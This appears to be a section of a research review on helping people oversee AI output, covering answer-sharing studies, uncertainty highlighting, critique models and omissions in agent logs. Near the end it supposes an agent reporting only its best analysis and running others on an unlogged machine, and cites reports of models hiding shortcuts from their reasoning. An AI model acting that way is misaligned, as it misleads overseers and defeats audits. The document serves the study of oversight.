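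Having people answer parts of a question may work better than splitting up the model's answer for them to review. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes people who saw a model's two most likely answers to a question. They adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong. Their accuracy rose only on questions the model got right. This pattern did not appear when people answered parts of the question without seeing the model's answers. For an agent's transcript, a designer could ask one reviewer whether the shop's page displays a discount, then use software to compare the reply with the agent's summary.

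### Highlighted text and the text around it

Highlighting can save a lot of time if it marks the right places. *U-Lens* (2026) describes a tool that points out doubtful statements in long AI answers. Participants could make five checks. On average, they used 1.75 of them on error-free text with an ordinary display and 0.13 with U-Lens. Each check took 2.65 minutes with U-Lens, compared with 3.52 with the ordinary display. In *HoT* (2025), people also checked answers faster when the text highlighted the facts a model had used.

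These are large savings, but nearly every passage that people checked with U-Lens contained an error. A tool that often marked correct text, or missed the worst errors, would save much less. The number of wasted checks also does not measure errors in text that readers never checked.

Highlighting uncertain claims is most likely to fail when a model is confidently wrong. A common way to estimate uncertainty is to have a model answer several times and check whether the answers agree. If it repeats the same false claim every time, the software treats the claim as certain and leaves it unmarked. *SpanUQ* (2026) warns that readers may then assume someone has checked the unmarked text.

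Some experimental evidence supports this concern. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people searched the web less and clicked fewer links when an AI's answer displayed its uncertainty about the relations between things. They did not agree with the AI more often, so the display may have replaced some of their own checking. Marking the uncertainty of individual words made people agree with the AI more but did not make them better at detecting errors.

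A designer could measure the risk by planting faults in both highlighted and unhighlighted text. If reviewers find more of the highlighted faults but fewer of the others than they would without highlighting, the tool has only moved their attention.

### Critiques by another model

A second model can read all of a long document and list possible faults for a person to examine. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran them through eleven AI review systems. The best system found 71 errors, the worst found 30, and together they found 93. Different models missed different errors, so a reviewer would catch considerably more by using more than one.

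However, the best system made 512 comments, about 51 per paper. Someone would have to sort through them, and Litvak did not measure how many were false. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) suggests that the share can vary widely between kinds of criticism. On papers without planted errors, a panel judged only 3% of the leading models' general criticisms to be false. For criticisms of the mathematics, the figure was 30% in astrophysics papers and 67% in machine-learning papers. An interface could show reviewers these rates next to each kind of criticism, so that they know which ones to doubt.

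People also have to notice when the critic is wrong. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed AI ratings of teaching videos, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts could tell correct ratings from wrong ones fairly well (*d′* of about 1.1) and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings, but they caught only 44% of the planted errors. Jain and colleagues mention a similar limit in earlier work on CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to find faults in code. CriticGPT did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than it did alone.

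### Facts missing from the record

The seven errors that no system found in Litvak's test were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statement that the researchers had reported every measure they used. Without that statement, a reader can't rule out that they tried many measures and reported only those that worked, but none of the AI systems raised this possibility. Every remaining sentence in the paper could be true, so a reader has to know what the paper should have included to notice the omission. Litvak did not test human reviewers, who might have missed it too.

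An agent could try three analyses and report only the one with the best result. If the software recorded all three, an auditor could find the other two in the log. If the agent ran them on another machine that keeps no record, the auditor could not discover them even by reading the transcript perfectly. The agent's written reasoning may also leave them out. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) reports that training can lead a model to take shortcuts without mentioning them in its reasoning.

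Software can make some omissions visible. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest marking any claimed outcome that no action in the log could have verified. For example, "All tests pass" would be marked if the log showed no test run. Like the lists of requirements that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried, these marks give the reader something to look for. A marked claim may still be true, because the tests may have run on a service that the log doesn't cover. The reviewer can check by running the tests again.
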